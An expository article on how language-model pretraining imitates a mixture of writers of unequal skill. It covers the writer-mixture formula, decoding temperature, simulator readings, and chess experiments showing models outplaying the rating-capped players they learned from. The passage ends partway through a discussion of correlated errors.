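# Language-model pretraining as imitation of human writers of mixed expertise

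## Pretraining as learning from many writers of unequal skill

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers build one in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the network until it predicts an enormous body of writing well, most of it by people. The result is called a base model. Post-training is everything they do afterwards to turn the base model into the assistant or coding tool that most people use.

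The training text comes from physicists and from people who half remember school physics, from professional programmers and from students in their first week, and plain pretraining does not label the text by the writer's skill. So it is not obvious whether the finished model should be as skilled as the average writer or the best one, or whether its skill should depend on what the user types. The answer matters for how people prompt these models and for which text developers choose to train on. It also helps explain why developers train further with human ratings and automatically checked answers when imitation has already taught the model so much.

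### Predicting the next token

A model reads text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far (the context, c), it outputs a probability q(w | c) for every token w in its vocabulary. During training the software looks up the token w* that actually came next in the corpus and charges the model a loss, which *Learning to vary* (2025), a paper on next-word prediction, writes as

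L = −log q(w* | c).

Training adjusts the network's parameters over trillions of tokens to lower the average cross-entropy loss. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, so it is 0.22 for a probability of 0.8 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

The pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. Suppose that after some question 70% of the texts in the corpus continue with answer A and 30% with answer B. If a model gives A the probability q and B the rest, its average loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). This is smallest at q = 0.7, where the loss is 0.61, compared with 1.39 for a model that puts 99% on A. The result is the same whether A is true or false. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) starts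 from the general result that minimising cross-entropy minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the corpus and the model. With enough representative text and perfect training, the model's probabilities would equal the rates at which people write each continuation.

Robotics has an older version of the same procedure, called behavioural cloning. Engineers record a person driving a car or flying a model helicopter, and a program learns to predict what that person did in each situation, without any measure of how well the driving or flying turned out. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) observe in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that language modelling rests on behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss, and they show in an appendix that the two objectives are equivalent. In language modelling, the situation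 is the text so far and the action is the next token (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024, *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The imitation-learning literature calls the person whose actions the program copies an "expert". This term is misleading here, since Foster and colleagues stress that their expert can follow any policy and need not be good at the task. "Demonstrator" is the safer word for anyone whose text a model learns to predict, with "expert" kept for demonstrators who have the skill in question.

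### The writer mixture

Now let the demonstrators differ. Suppose each text has a writer of some type t, and the corpus does not record the type. The ordinary rules of probability then give

P(next | context) = Σₜ P(t | context) × P(next | context, t).

The second factor is how writers of type t go on from this context. The first is how likely it is that a writer of type t produced the context, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

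P(t | context) = P(t) × P(context | t) / Σₛ P(s) × P(context | s),

where s runs over all the types. This weighted average is the writer mixture. The same sum turns up in robot learning: *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles* (2020), which looks for ways to stop outsiders from cloning a controller, derives it for an observer who copies several controllers without seeing which one acted. Kang and colleagues write it as an integral over hidden states of the author, including emotions, beliefs and goals as well as identity. One detail is easy to miss. P(t) counts text and not heads, so a prolific writer, or one whose posts a hundred other sites have copied, carries more weight than a careful specialist who publishes once a year.

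As a numerical example, suppose three types of writer answer factual questions, and the prompt uses technical wording that experts are much more likely than novices to write.

| Writer type | Share of text | Right answers | Chance of writing the technical prompt | Share × chance | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10% | 95% | 0.50 | 0.050 | 54% |
| Amateur | 30% | 70% | 0.10 | 0.030 | 33% |
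| Novice | 60% | 40% | 0.02 | 0.012 | 13% |

If the prompt gives no clue to its writer, the model answers correctly 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 54.5% of the time, which is the average over all the text. With the technical prompt, the weights shift to those in the last column and accuracy rises to about 80%, although the model has learned no new facts. A real prompt would be far less likely to come from any given writer than the one-in-two chance used here, but only the ratios matter, and here they are 25 to 5 to 1. Adding text that shifts the weights in this way is called conditioning. Where writers keep to what they know, the topic alone, even without jargon, shifts the weights towards those who are competent in it.

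These figures assume that the model draws its answer at random from its learned probabilities, which is equivalent to picking a writer according to the weights and letting that writer answer. The model's accuracy is therefore a weighted average of the writers' accuracies, with weights that change with the context. In this example, a second, independent technical cue of the same strength would raise the experts' weight to 89% and the model's accuracy to 92%, but no number of such cues would raise it above the experts' own 95%.

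The context also includes what the model has just written, so an early mistake makes the rest of the text more like the work of a writer who makes such mistakes. For example, the model might answer two questions in a row after the uninformative prompt. Assuming that each writer's answers are independent of one another, a right first answer gives experts and amateurs more weight and raises the chance of a right second answer to 61%. A wrong first answer raises the novices' weight to 79% and lowers the chance to 47%.

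The formula is an identity, so no experiment could refute it as a description of an ideal predictor. Actual networks can depart from it by misjudging who is writing or by failing to learn how the experts continue the text, which is usually the harder part to learn. The 80% figure depends on the network being good enough to reproduce the experts' answers.

### Temperature, greedy decoding and post-training

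Random drawing is only one way to generate text from a model. Most systems have a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales them to add up to one. At T = 1, the probabilities don't change. Below 1, probability shifts from unlikely tokens to likely ones. In the limit of T = 0, the model always picks the most probable next token, which is called greedy decoding.

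In the three-writer example, suppose each question has two possible answers and each type of writer is equally reliable on every question. The right answer's probability then starts at 54.5% and rises to 59% at T = 0.5 and 86% at T = 0.1. Under greedy decoding the model gives the right answer every time, so a low temperature works like a majority vote among the writers. This result depends on the assumption of equal reliability, because correlated errors, the mistakes that many writers share, survive the vote. If 60% of the weighted text on a question repeats a popular misconception, greedy decoding repeats it every time. A smaller problem is that greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which does not always produce the most probable complete answer.

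Post-training changes the probabilities themselves. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes the aim of post-training as better behaviour in the uses that matter after general pretraining. Kang and colleagues say that, in terms of the formula, post-training on instructions makes the personality part of the hidden author largely independent of the context, because developers want one consistent voice whoever is asking.

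One study tested how closely language models match human writing, using seven pairs of open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each pair was a base model and its instruction-tuned version, with 7 to 24 billion parameters. The models continued real conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads, chats with AI systems and dialogues about practical tasks. If a model has learned how people write, it should predict human replies about as well as its own samples. The base models came close to doing so. The tuned models assigned much higher probability to their own output than to human replies, even though their prompt told them to simulate the user. This is decent evidence that base models approximate a mixture of people and that tuned ones have moved away from it. However, the test covers everyday conversation, and a model could pass it while giving experts too little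 weight on hard questions. The base models also sometimes drifted off topic or lost track of the simulated person's goal. The best results overall came from having the base model propose several replies and the tuned model choose one.

### Agents, simulators and roles

What a network has learned when it predicts such a mixture well is a matter of interpretation, and three readings have shaped the discussion.

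Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the most testable account of how a model learns from such a mix of writers. He argues that to predict a document, a model has to infer something about its writer's beliefs and aims, and that these inferred properties then steer what it generates next. He demonstrates this with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and the last third believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no author labels, and trained a small LSTM on them, a kind of recurrent network that transformers have since displaced. The network's samples contradicted one another, as the encyclopedia's articles did. Individually, 31% of the samples fitted an author of the first type, 33% fitted one of the second, and 36% could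 only have come from an author who believes everything. A linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for first-type articles, 89% of the output followed that type's beliefs.

So the network had learned the hidden variable t without being given it, and the variable controlled what it produced. Andreas finds a partial counterpart in ordinary text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and forcing that unit high or low changed the tone of the reviews the network generated.

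Andreas claims only that models sometimes form approximate and partial representations of this kind, and his evidence covers narrow aspects of an author's state, all in English. His opening samples, in which a physicist and a layperson make different predictions about falling objects, come from a version of GPT-3 that had already been through post-training, so they show little about base models. The comparison by Kang and colleagues fills part of that gap with newer models, but it measures only the text they produce, not their internal representations.

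The simulator reading comes from *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus. It distinguishes the trained model from the characters, or simulacra, that appear when the model runs. In this reading, the model resembles a rule that continues any scene from a given beginning. The characters it produces can have goals and expertise, but the model has none of its own and continues a foolish character as readily as an expert one.

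Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, adopt this picture and add the more familiar one of an actor playing a part. They illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. A person who agrees to think of an object settles on one, but a language model doesn't unless it writes the object down out of the player's sight. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues think the same holds for the character itself, in that a spread of characters is consistent with the conversation at any moment and each new line narrows it. This spread is P(t | context). They take no position on whether the network represents these characters explicitly, whereas Andreas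 does.

All three readings imply that a base model has no skill level of its own, only that of the persona (the character or type of writer) that the text evokes. Shanahan and colleagues make the same claim about honesty and temperament, arguing that a base model has no "true authentic voice" beneath its roles. They also explain some confident errors this way. If a model's training text ends before Argentina won the World Cup in 2022, the model names France as champions when playing a knowledgeable assistant, because a knowledgeable person would have said so in the years after 2018. It is less clear how far this picture applies to post-trained systems, though the persona selection model builds directly on it. This later proposal holds that post-training selects one of the characters learned in pretraining.

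### Whether a predictor can exceed the people it predicts

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that a model trained on human text need not be limited to human ability. One commenter in the debate reported hearing the opposite view from skilled engineers at Google, who held that neural networks must stop at human level because the internet is at human level.

Yudkowsky's simplest example of text that is harder to predict than to write is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The page's author only had to choose primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right reads the product first and must factor it to predict the next token, which nobody can do for large primes. Scrambled passwords followed by the originals are hard to predict for the same reason. To a lesser degree, so are the results section of a scientific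 paper and a news report of an event that no one foresaw. A writer may also spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict in one pass through its layers. Yudkowsky adds that predicting mistakes is different from making them, since an actress who knows a man well enough to play his every error correctly is not as error-prone as he is. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do.

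P(next | context, t) describes what comes next in texts of type t, which can differ from what a writer of that type could produce from the context alone. A teacher copying from an answer key writes 100% right answers without being able to solve the problems, but a perfect predictor of her worksheets would have to solve them. In the three-writer example, the experts' 95% is a limit on their skill only if they had nothing but the question to work from. The actress example shows that a writer's ability can also exceed the skill displayed in the text. Similarly, however able a perfect predictor might be, its samples would contain human errors at the human rate, because that is what it predicts.

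Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed with much of this in his reply, then asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what people write, or by predicting what they write. The loss function cannot settle this question. A model could be asked directly how a news story will turn out, or asked to predict a person reasoning step by step about how it will turn out. If the second gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people take, which work for the model for the same reason they work for people. Christiano also doubted that a task's difficulty reveals much about a system that is nowhere near mastering it. For example, in a game of rock-paper-scissors where each player sees the other's move in advance, but encrypted, perfect play requires breaking the code, but a player can win a third of the time without breaking it.

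Jan Kulveit, another researcher in the field, objected to the claim that predicting text is harder than being human. He argued that brains also learn partly by predicting what their senses will deliver next, and that this task has no upper limit either. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same comparison. In Kulveit's view, people and models differ in the data they predict and the resources they can use to predict it. A system with limited capacity will not devote that capacity to unpredictable slips. The most efficient way to predict systematic errors is often to run the process that produces them, which makes predicting hard to distinguish from imitating.

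Others in the thread argued about chess. A commenter called titotal thought that a future model trained only on every human game would learn to play like a superb human but lose badly to the chess program Stockfish. Tom Shlomi answered that texts often give the outcome before the events, so if game records name the winner first, a good enough predictor could reach superhuman play when a user begins a record by stating that White wins. titotal replied that this would still be pattern matching on human games. The thread contains no experiments on the question, but researchers have since trained models on human games and measured how well they play.

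Part of the disagreement is about wording. A later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that the essay argues that the training task is prediction, while its title asserts that the trained model is a predictor and not an imitator. Another reply says that people use "GPT" for two different things, and that janus's word "simulator" is right for one of them. Once the claims are separated, Yudkowsky's argument against a built-in ceiling holds up, and even his critics mostly accept it. But it doesn't estimate how far any actual model gets, and Christiano's and Kulveit's points about limited systems are stronger on that question. The reviewer adds that the question of what a model could do on human text alone had become "academic" by 2024, since developers were already adding machine-written data and training on human feedback. That is fair for finished products, but the question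 still applies to base models.

### Where the comparison with robots is loose

Behavioural cloning comes from a setting in which someone deliberately demonstrates a task for a machine, but hardly anyone who wrote text on the web was doing that. A question on a forum may be followed by a joke, a complaint about the question or three more questions, and a base model that continues with any of these has predicted well. A user who wants an answer therefore has to write a prompt that an answer would be likely to follow. Shanahan and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to start with a short preamble that introduces a helpful assistant, like the opening of a play, and add some sample dialogue. A base model may therefore reply unhelpfully either because the writers it draws on lacked the skill to answer or because they weren't trying to.

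A language model also can't consult its demonstrators during pretraining. In robotics, a learner that drifts into an unfamiliar situation can sometimes ask its teacher what to do, which matters because small departures lead to situations that the demonstrations never covered. Nobody can ask millions of web authors how they would have continued a model's half-mistaken paragraph. How much this harms performance is disputed. In the older theory, the drop in performance grows with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues prove that with the logarithmic loss it need not grow with length, provided that the total reward at stake stays fixed and the network can represent the demonstrator's behaviour. Their strongest results are for demonstrators who always act the same way in the same situation. A mixture of writers is random, and for random demonstrators they show that growth with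 the square of the length can be unavoidable when the total reward at stake rises with length, unless further conditions hold.

The last difference concerns what writers knew and left out. A restaurant reviewer who writes that the soup was cold has tasted the soup. A model trained on thousands of such reviews learns where such a sentence tends to appear, and it writes one just as confidently about a restaurant it has no information on. The imitation-learning literature treats this as a problem of hidden causes. According to *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022), a learner may be unable to copy an expert properly when the expert's choices depend on something that the learner cannot see and that leaves no other trace. If the hidden fact does leave traces over time, a learner that uses the whole history can eventually infer it. Even then, in a simplified decision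 problem, learners trained only on recorded demonstrations, as in pretraining, matched the expert under some conditions and failed under others, with a sharp switch between the two. Learners that could act for themselves during training did not show that switch.

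## Chess models that outplay the people they learned from

Chess ratings can show whether a model plays better than the people it learned from. Players on the website Lichess have ratings that rise when they win and fall when they lose, so researchers can train a model only on games by players below a certain rating and then measure the model's rating. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment in *Transcendence*, their term for a model doing better at a task than any of the people whose behaviour it learned to predict.

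### Three models with a rating cap

Zhang and colleagues started from about a billion Lichess games played between January and October 2023. They trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. These are modest ratings for Lichess, where the mean was 1525 and 5% of people were below 1000 when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) described the site in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*.

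The models trained on each game as text in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict it one character at a time. The text included the result but not the players' ratings. The models were given no board or rules, so they had to learn both from the moves alone.

The researchers rated each model by playing it 100 times against each of three levels of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. They had estimated the Lichess ratings of those levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game. They used sampling temperatures from 0.001, which is nearly greedy decoding, to 1.5.

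At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, although Zhang and colleagues elsewhere put the 1000 model nearer 1450. Both exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, and the model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. The players were rated in games against people and the models in games against an engine, which could explain a small difference in ratings. But the 1000 model finished about 450 points above the best player it had learned from, which is too large a difference to explain that way.

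### Why random drawing cannot win and greedy decoding can

Zhang and colleagues explain the role of temperature with a simplified setting. There are k players, and in every position each of them is equally likely to be the one who moves. Let fᵢ(m | x) be the probability that player i makes move m in position x, and let r(x, m) be the reward for that move, for example 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. An ideal model again matches the frequencies in its training data:

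f(m | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(m | x).

This is the writer mixture with the same weights everywhere. If the model draws its move at temperature 1, its expected reward in position x is

Σₘ r(x, m) f(m | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ [ Σₘ r(x, m) fᵢ(m | x) ].

The part in square brackets is what player i would expect to earn in that position. Averaging both sides over all positions gives

R(model) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ),

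since an average can't be larger than the largest number in it. This is Proposition 1 of the paper.

The proof requires every player to be equally likely to act in every position. Otherwise, each player's weight could vary by position, and a model that drew mostly on endgame specialists in endgames might beat every individual player even at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it for later work.

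The proof doesn't apply to greedy decoding, which picks the most common move instead of averaging the players' rewards. Suppose that in any given position 40% of the players find the right move and 10% make each of six different blunders. A model that samples at temperature 1 picks the right move 40% of the time. That rises to 73% at a temperature of 0.5, 98% at 0.25, and 100% under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding succeeds because the right move is more common than any single blunder, even though most players miss it.

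For the greedy model to beat the best player in this example, the 40% who find the right move must be different people in different positions. If the same players were right every time, they would be perfect and the model could only equal them. The blunders must also be scattered, because if more players make the same blunder than find the right move, the model will play the blunder.

Three further propositions generalize this result. According to Proposition 2, low-temperature sampling beats the best demonstrator if and only if greedy decoding does, because sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature falls.

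Proposition 3 shows that a model can outplay its source even when it learns from a single player. The player makes a random move with probability ρ and otherwise plays the best one. With n legal moves, the best move has probability (1 − ρ) + ρ/n and every other move has ρ/n. A model that learned these probabilities and always chose the most likely move (greedy decoding) would therefore play perfectly for any ρ below 1. For example, a player who moves at random 70% of the time, with 20 legal moves, makes the best move 33.5% of the time and each of the others 3.5% of the time.

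In Proposition 4, each of k players is perfect in one kind of position and moves at random in all the others, an extreme case of unequal knowledge across topics. The random moves spread evenly over the legal moves, so the one specialist's choice makes the right move the most likely. With ten players and 20 legal moves, the right move gets 14.5% of the probability and each wrong one gets 4.5%.

Real players don't err uniformly at random, and they don't all visit the same positions. Zhang and colleagues point out that after about move 15 most games have reached positions that no other game contains, so each position has only one recorded move. Any vote therefore depends on generalisation, with the network pooling what many players did in similar positions. As evidence that it can do this, they show a map of the network's internal states in which positions with similar prospects of winning lie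 close together. The map is suggestive at best, and the ratings are much stronger evidence.

### A few positions account for the gain

To find out where the improvement comes from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the model capped at 1000 played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish level. At each of the model's turns, they drew 100 alternative moves at temperature 1 and used Stockfish's evaluation to estimate the chance of winning after each move. They repeated the comparison for temperature 0.75.

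| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Gain over temperature 1 | Move is Stockfish's first choice | Among its top three | Among its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 2.15 points | 29.61% | 54.26% | 66.86% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 0.99 points | 25.08% | 47.84% | 60.37% |
| 1.0 | 37.80% | 0 | 22.61% | 44.00% | 56.27% |

The gain from a low temperature is very uneven across positions, which helps explain how an average of about two percentage points per move can accompany a rise of several hundred rating points. In many positions the temperature hardly matters, and in some the low setting adds more than five percentage points. Zhang and colleagues connect this with the way weak players often lose, by playing reasonably until they blunder at a critical moment. If different players blunder differently, the good move is still the most common one, so a low temperature selects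 it at those moments.

The model's play in the table is also far from the perfect play of the simplified examples. Even at the lowest temperature, its move matches Stockfish's first choice less than a third of the time.

That leaves the model capped at 1500. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games were too uniform. They measured variety with normalised entropy,

H(x) = −Σₘ p(m | x) log₂ p(m | x) / log₂ n,

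where p(m | x) is the share of players who make move m in position x and n is the number of legal moves. H is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if the players spread evenly over all of them. For the 40% example above, with 30 legal moves, it is about 0.51. The researchers sampled a million games from each training set and averaged H over the positions for which they had more than 100 recorded moves, which gave them between 2,681 and 3,169 positions per set. The average fell as the cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500. In their interpretation, a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who often slips at random, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble one rated 2000 who slips at random.

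This is plausible, but the evidence is limited to three training sets, and the measure covers only openings, the start of the middlegame and endgames, since most other positions occur only once. Another explanation also fits the ratings. The two successful models were trained on games with very different rating caps but ended up at about the same level, which may be the best a network of this size can do when it learns from text. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, had already trained a 50-million-parameter network on Lichess games with an average rating of 1690, and he judged the network weaker than that average. Zhang and colleagues built on his code. Training a much larger network on the games capped at 1500 would help distinguish between the two explanations.

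The researchers also ran experiments outside chess. In an artificial sorting task with ten classes, they trained a model on labels from five simulated labellers, each using a different distorted version of the correct rule. The model beat the best labeller when the labellers differed a lot and the temperature was low. They then tested pretrained language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, a standard reading-comprehension test, and found that lower temperatures improved the scores. This second result doesn't show that the models outperformed the people who wrote the pretraining text, because nobody knows how well those people would have done on the test.

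The effect removes errors, and Zhang and colleagues state that it is not evidence that a model can reason in new ways or find solutions that a human expert could not. Their theory also assumes that the model faces the same kinds of situation in use as in training, and they say that extending the theory to reasoning would mean dropping that assumption. The result supports the earlier claim that a model trained to predict people is not limited to their level of skill, but it does not suggest that a model trained on human games could rival Stockfish.

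### Reading a player's skill from the network

A good predictor should use a player's earlier moves to estimate how strong the next one will be, but the voting account treats all the players as one crowd. Karvonen tested whether a chess network makes this kind of estimate. He trained two networks, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict 16 million Lichess games character by character, again without ratings. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time.

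He then used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activations. One set of probes identified the contents of each square of the board with 99.6% accuracy. Another used activations from between turns 25 and 35 to classify White as rated below 1550 or above 2050, with 90.5% accuracy on the larger network. The same kind of probe was 69.3% accurate on an untrained network with random weights, so some of the information is easy to extract from the moves themselves. The other 21 points come from training. Skill is harder to infer for players in the middle of the range, or from opening moves alone. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) used simple statistics of move sequences to assign players to one of seven skill groups, and its accuracy after 16 half-moves was at most 31.7%.

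A probe shows that information is present but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. The difference is a direction in the network's internal space that represents skill. He added this direction to the activations or subtracted it from them while the network played 5,000 games per condition against the lowest level of Stockfish, which he estimates is rated about 1300. Draws count as half a win in the results.

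| Network and starting position | No change | Skill direction added | Skill direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

From the normal starting position, adding the skill direction helps only a little. Karvonen suggests this is because the training games were already better than anything the network could play. After 20 random moves, the larger network's results get much worse, and adding the skill direction raises its win rate by a factor of 2.6. The results probably drop because a game with a senseless opening looks like the work of very weak players, so the network predicts more weak play. When Karvonen applied his skill probe to 4,000 such games, it classified 99.4% of them as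 low-skill.

This is good evidence that the writer mixture describes something real inside such a network. The random opening conditions the model to play less skillfully, and the added direction partly reverses this without changing the text, though 43.2% is still well short of 69.6%. Random openings also lead to strange positions that few training games cover, and a better estimate of the players' skill can't help with that.

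### Models with a chosen rating

Karvonen's networks have to infer how strong the players are, but other researchers specify it because they want a program that plays like a person of a given level. The traditional way to make a beatable opponent is to limit how many moves ahead an engine searches. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 such versions of Stockfish on how often they chose the move a human player had made. The stronger versions predicted people's moves better at almost every level, including those of weak players. Weakened engines make different mistakes from the ones people make.

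Maia consists of nine neural networks, each trained on human games from one narrow band of ratings between 1100 and 1900. When every network was tested on about 500,000 positions from each band, each one predicted human moves best near the band it was trained on. Selecting the data this way gives each network one type of player instead of a mixture, so it has little left to infer about who is moving.

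*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the one behind *Transcendence*, instead gives the model both players' ratings, encoded at the start of each game. The model, Allie, has 355 million parameters and learned from 91 million blitz games, sampled so that all skill levels were about equally common. Several versions of Allie then played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess.

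Allie's results show a limit to how much low temperature helps. Against opponents rated 2500, a version that set its rating to match its opponent's and sampled moves at temperature 1 performed at 2136. A greedy version with its rating set to 2500 reached 2260. Greedy decoding added about 120 points but left the model 240 points below the players it was meant to imitate. Choosing the most likely move works like a vote among those players, which greatly improves on the play of beginners because their blunders are frequent and varied. Strong players blunder less, and much of their advantage comes from calculating several moves ahead, which a network that answers in one pass may fail to reproduce.

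Search closed the gap. Allie also learned to predict who would win and how long a person would think about each move. One version used these predictions to explore an average of 50 possible continuations per move, with more where it predicted a person would think longer, and it performed at 2528. It reached 2318 when the same budget was spread evenly over all moves. All the training data came from human games, but predicting the winner goes beyond behavioural cloning because it uses information about how the moves turned out.

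A network can play very strong chess without search. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, cite earlier networks that reached grandmaster strength without it by learning from a strong engine's evaluations. They also trained one network design on two kinds of games. Trained on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself, it became a strong player that needs only one evaluation per move and solves 93.5% of a set of chess puzzles. Trained on human games, with both players' ratings in the input, it became Maia-3, which correctly predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 55.9% for Allie with search, 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. Learning from humans, and not only the lack of time to calculate, therefore probably held Allie back.

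A model set to a low rating could play badly because it no longer represents the board accurately, or because it does but still makes a weak move. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, examined this question in Maia-2, a single network that takes the rating as an input. They collected more than a million positions in which it blunders at the lowest setting and finds the best move at higher ones. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating setting. The researchers then retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into a move, using a separate version for each of 71 concepts. In the lowest rating band, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share still reached 80.0% when they trained that layer only on internal states from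 the highest setting.

Maia-2 therefore keeps most of the relevant knowledge when it imitates a weak player. The experiment covers only positions the network can already solve at a high rating setting, so it recovers hidden skill rather than creating new skill. The concepts also describe only the current board, not plans several moves deep. Jiao and colleagues add that they have not shown the same for language models, where a prompt asking for a novice is a much vaguer instruction than a rating.

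### Estimating skill without labels

Greedy decoding gives a beginner's move the same weight as a master's. A weighted vote should do better, but setting the weights requires some knowledge of who is good. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) shows how to estimate skill from the demonstrations. The method requires a record of which player played which game, but no information about anyone's strength.

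It assumes that there is an ideal way to play, π, and that each player follows it imperfectly. For a player with expertise ρ in a given position, with n legal moves,

P(move | position, player) = ρ × π(move | position) + (1 − ρ)/n.

If π always picks one best move and there are 20 legal moves, a player with ρ = 0.9 makes the best move 90.5% of the time, and one with ρ = 0.1 makes it 14.5% of the time. Expertise can vary by position. The program learns one list of numbers for the skills each position requires and another for the skills each player has, then combines them into a value of ρ between 0 and 1.

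The program fits π and all the values of ρ together to make the recorded moves as probable as possible. If a player's moves look random compared with the current estimate of π, that player's ρ falls and their moves then influence π less. A less noisy estimate of π then makes it easier to tell which players follow it. Ordinary behavioural cloning is the special case in which every ρ is 1. Beliaev and colleagues compared the method with others on simulated grid worlds, robot control and human chess endgames. It outperformed them in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average, and they report that it can outperform even the best demonstrator.

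The gain depends on assumptions much like those of Proposition 3. Errors in the formula are uniformly random, so players who share a mistake would tend to look skilled. The data alone may also not distinguish good players following a slightly erratic ideal from poor players following a precise one, because both can produce the same moves. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the method finds the true π only under further conditions, including that it already correctly describes which skills each position demands. The method also needs names, which much of the text on the web lacks. Karvonen's networks had no names either and inferred players' skill from the moves, but they used it to predict weak players faithfully, whereas this method is meant to filter out the weakness.

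In *REALM*, Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to language models. They fine-tuned models of 80 to 780 million parameters on text that crowdworkers had labelled, for example as toxic or harmless, and estimated one expertise value per worker. On three collections where the workers differed widely in reliability, the method did better than every alternative, including a majority vote taken before training, in all 12 configurations. Its average lead over the best alternative was 2.9 percentage points. However, the researchers had built the training pools from the most and the least reliable workers, a mix that gives such a method the most to gain, and the models only had to choose from a short list of labels.

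## Simulated writers who each know part of the facts

All chess players attempt the same task, so a single rating can describe each one's skill. Writers are harder to rank, because a lawyer who is reliable on contracts may know nothing about encryption. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied such differences in knowledge by simulating writers in an invented world, where they could decide exactly what each writer knew.

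The world has about 25,000 entities, such as people and countries, and 54,500 facts of 39 kinds that connect them. Abreu and colleagues took its structure from a graph of real facts and had a language model rename everything, so that no pretrained model could already know the answers. Each simulated writer has its own copy of the facts, with errors. Each error swaps an entity for another of the same type, such as one country for another. To produce a paragraph, the writer picks an entity at random and writes a sentence for each fact about it, such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is Galadron Abyss." The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on paragraphs from all the writers, then tested whether it completed such sentences with the true answer.

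### Independent errors

The simplest experiment gives every writer the same chance of being right about each fact, independently of the other writers. GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) was trained on 10 million paragraphs by 100 writers who each knew 20% of the facts. It answered more than 80% of the questions correctly under greedy decoding, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to the writers'. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill denoising". It is the same majority vote as in the chess experiments, except that the writers' votes are for names instead of moves.

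The vote works only with many writers and many possible wrong answers. With five such writers, two or more would agree on the truth for only 26% of the facts. If there were a hundred writers but only four possible answers, each wrong answer would get about 27 votes and the truth would get 20.

All the writers here are equally good, so beating the best of them is no harder than beating the average. If one of the hundred writers knew 95% of the facts, that writer's single vote would hardly change the model's answers, and the model would probably do worse than that writer.

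Real people also make the same mistakes as each other. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared random errors with consistent ones by training small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random, and in another every error on a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov measured how much probability the model gave the correct solution, compared with all the wrong ones the error generator could have produced. A model that only matched the frequencies in the corpus would score 50%.

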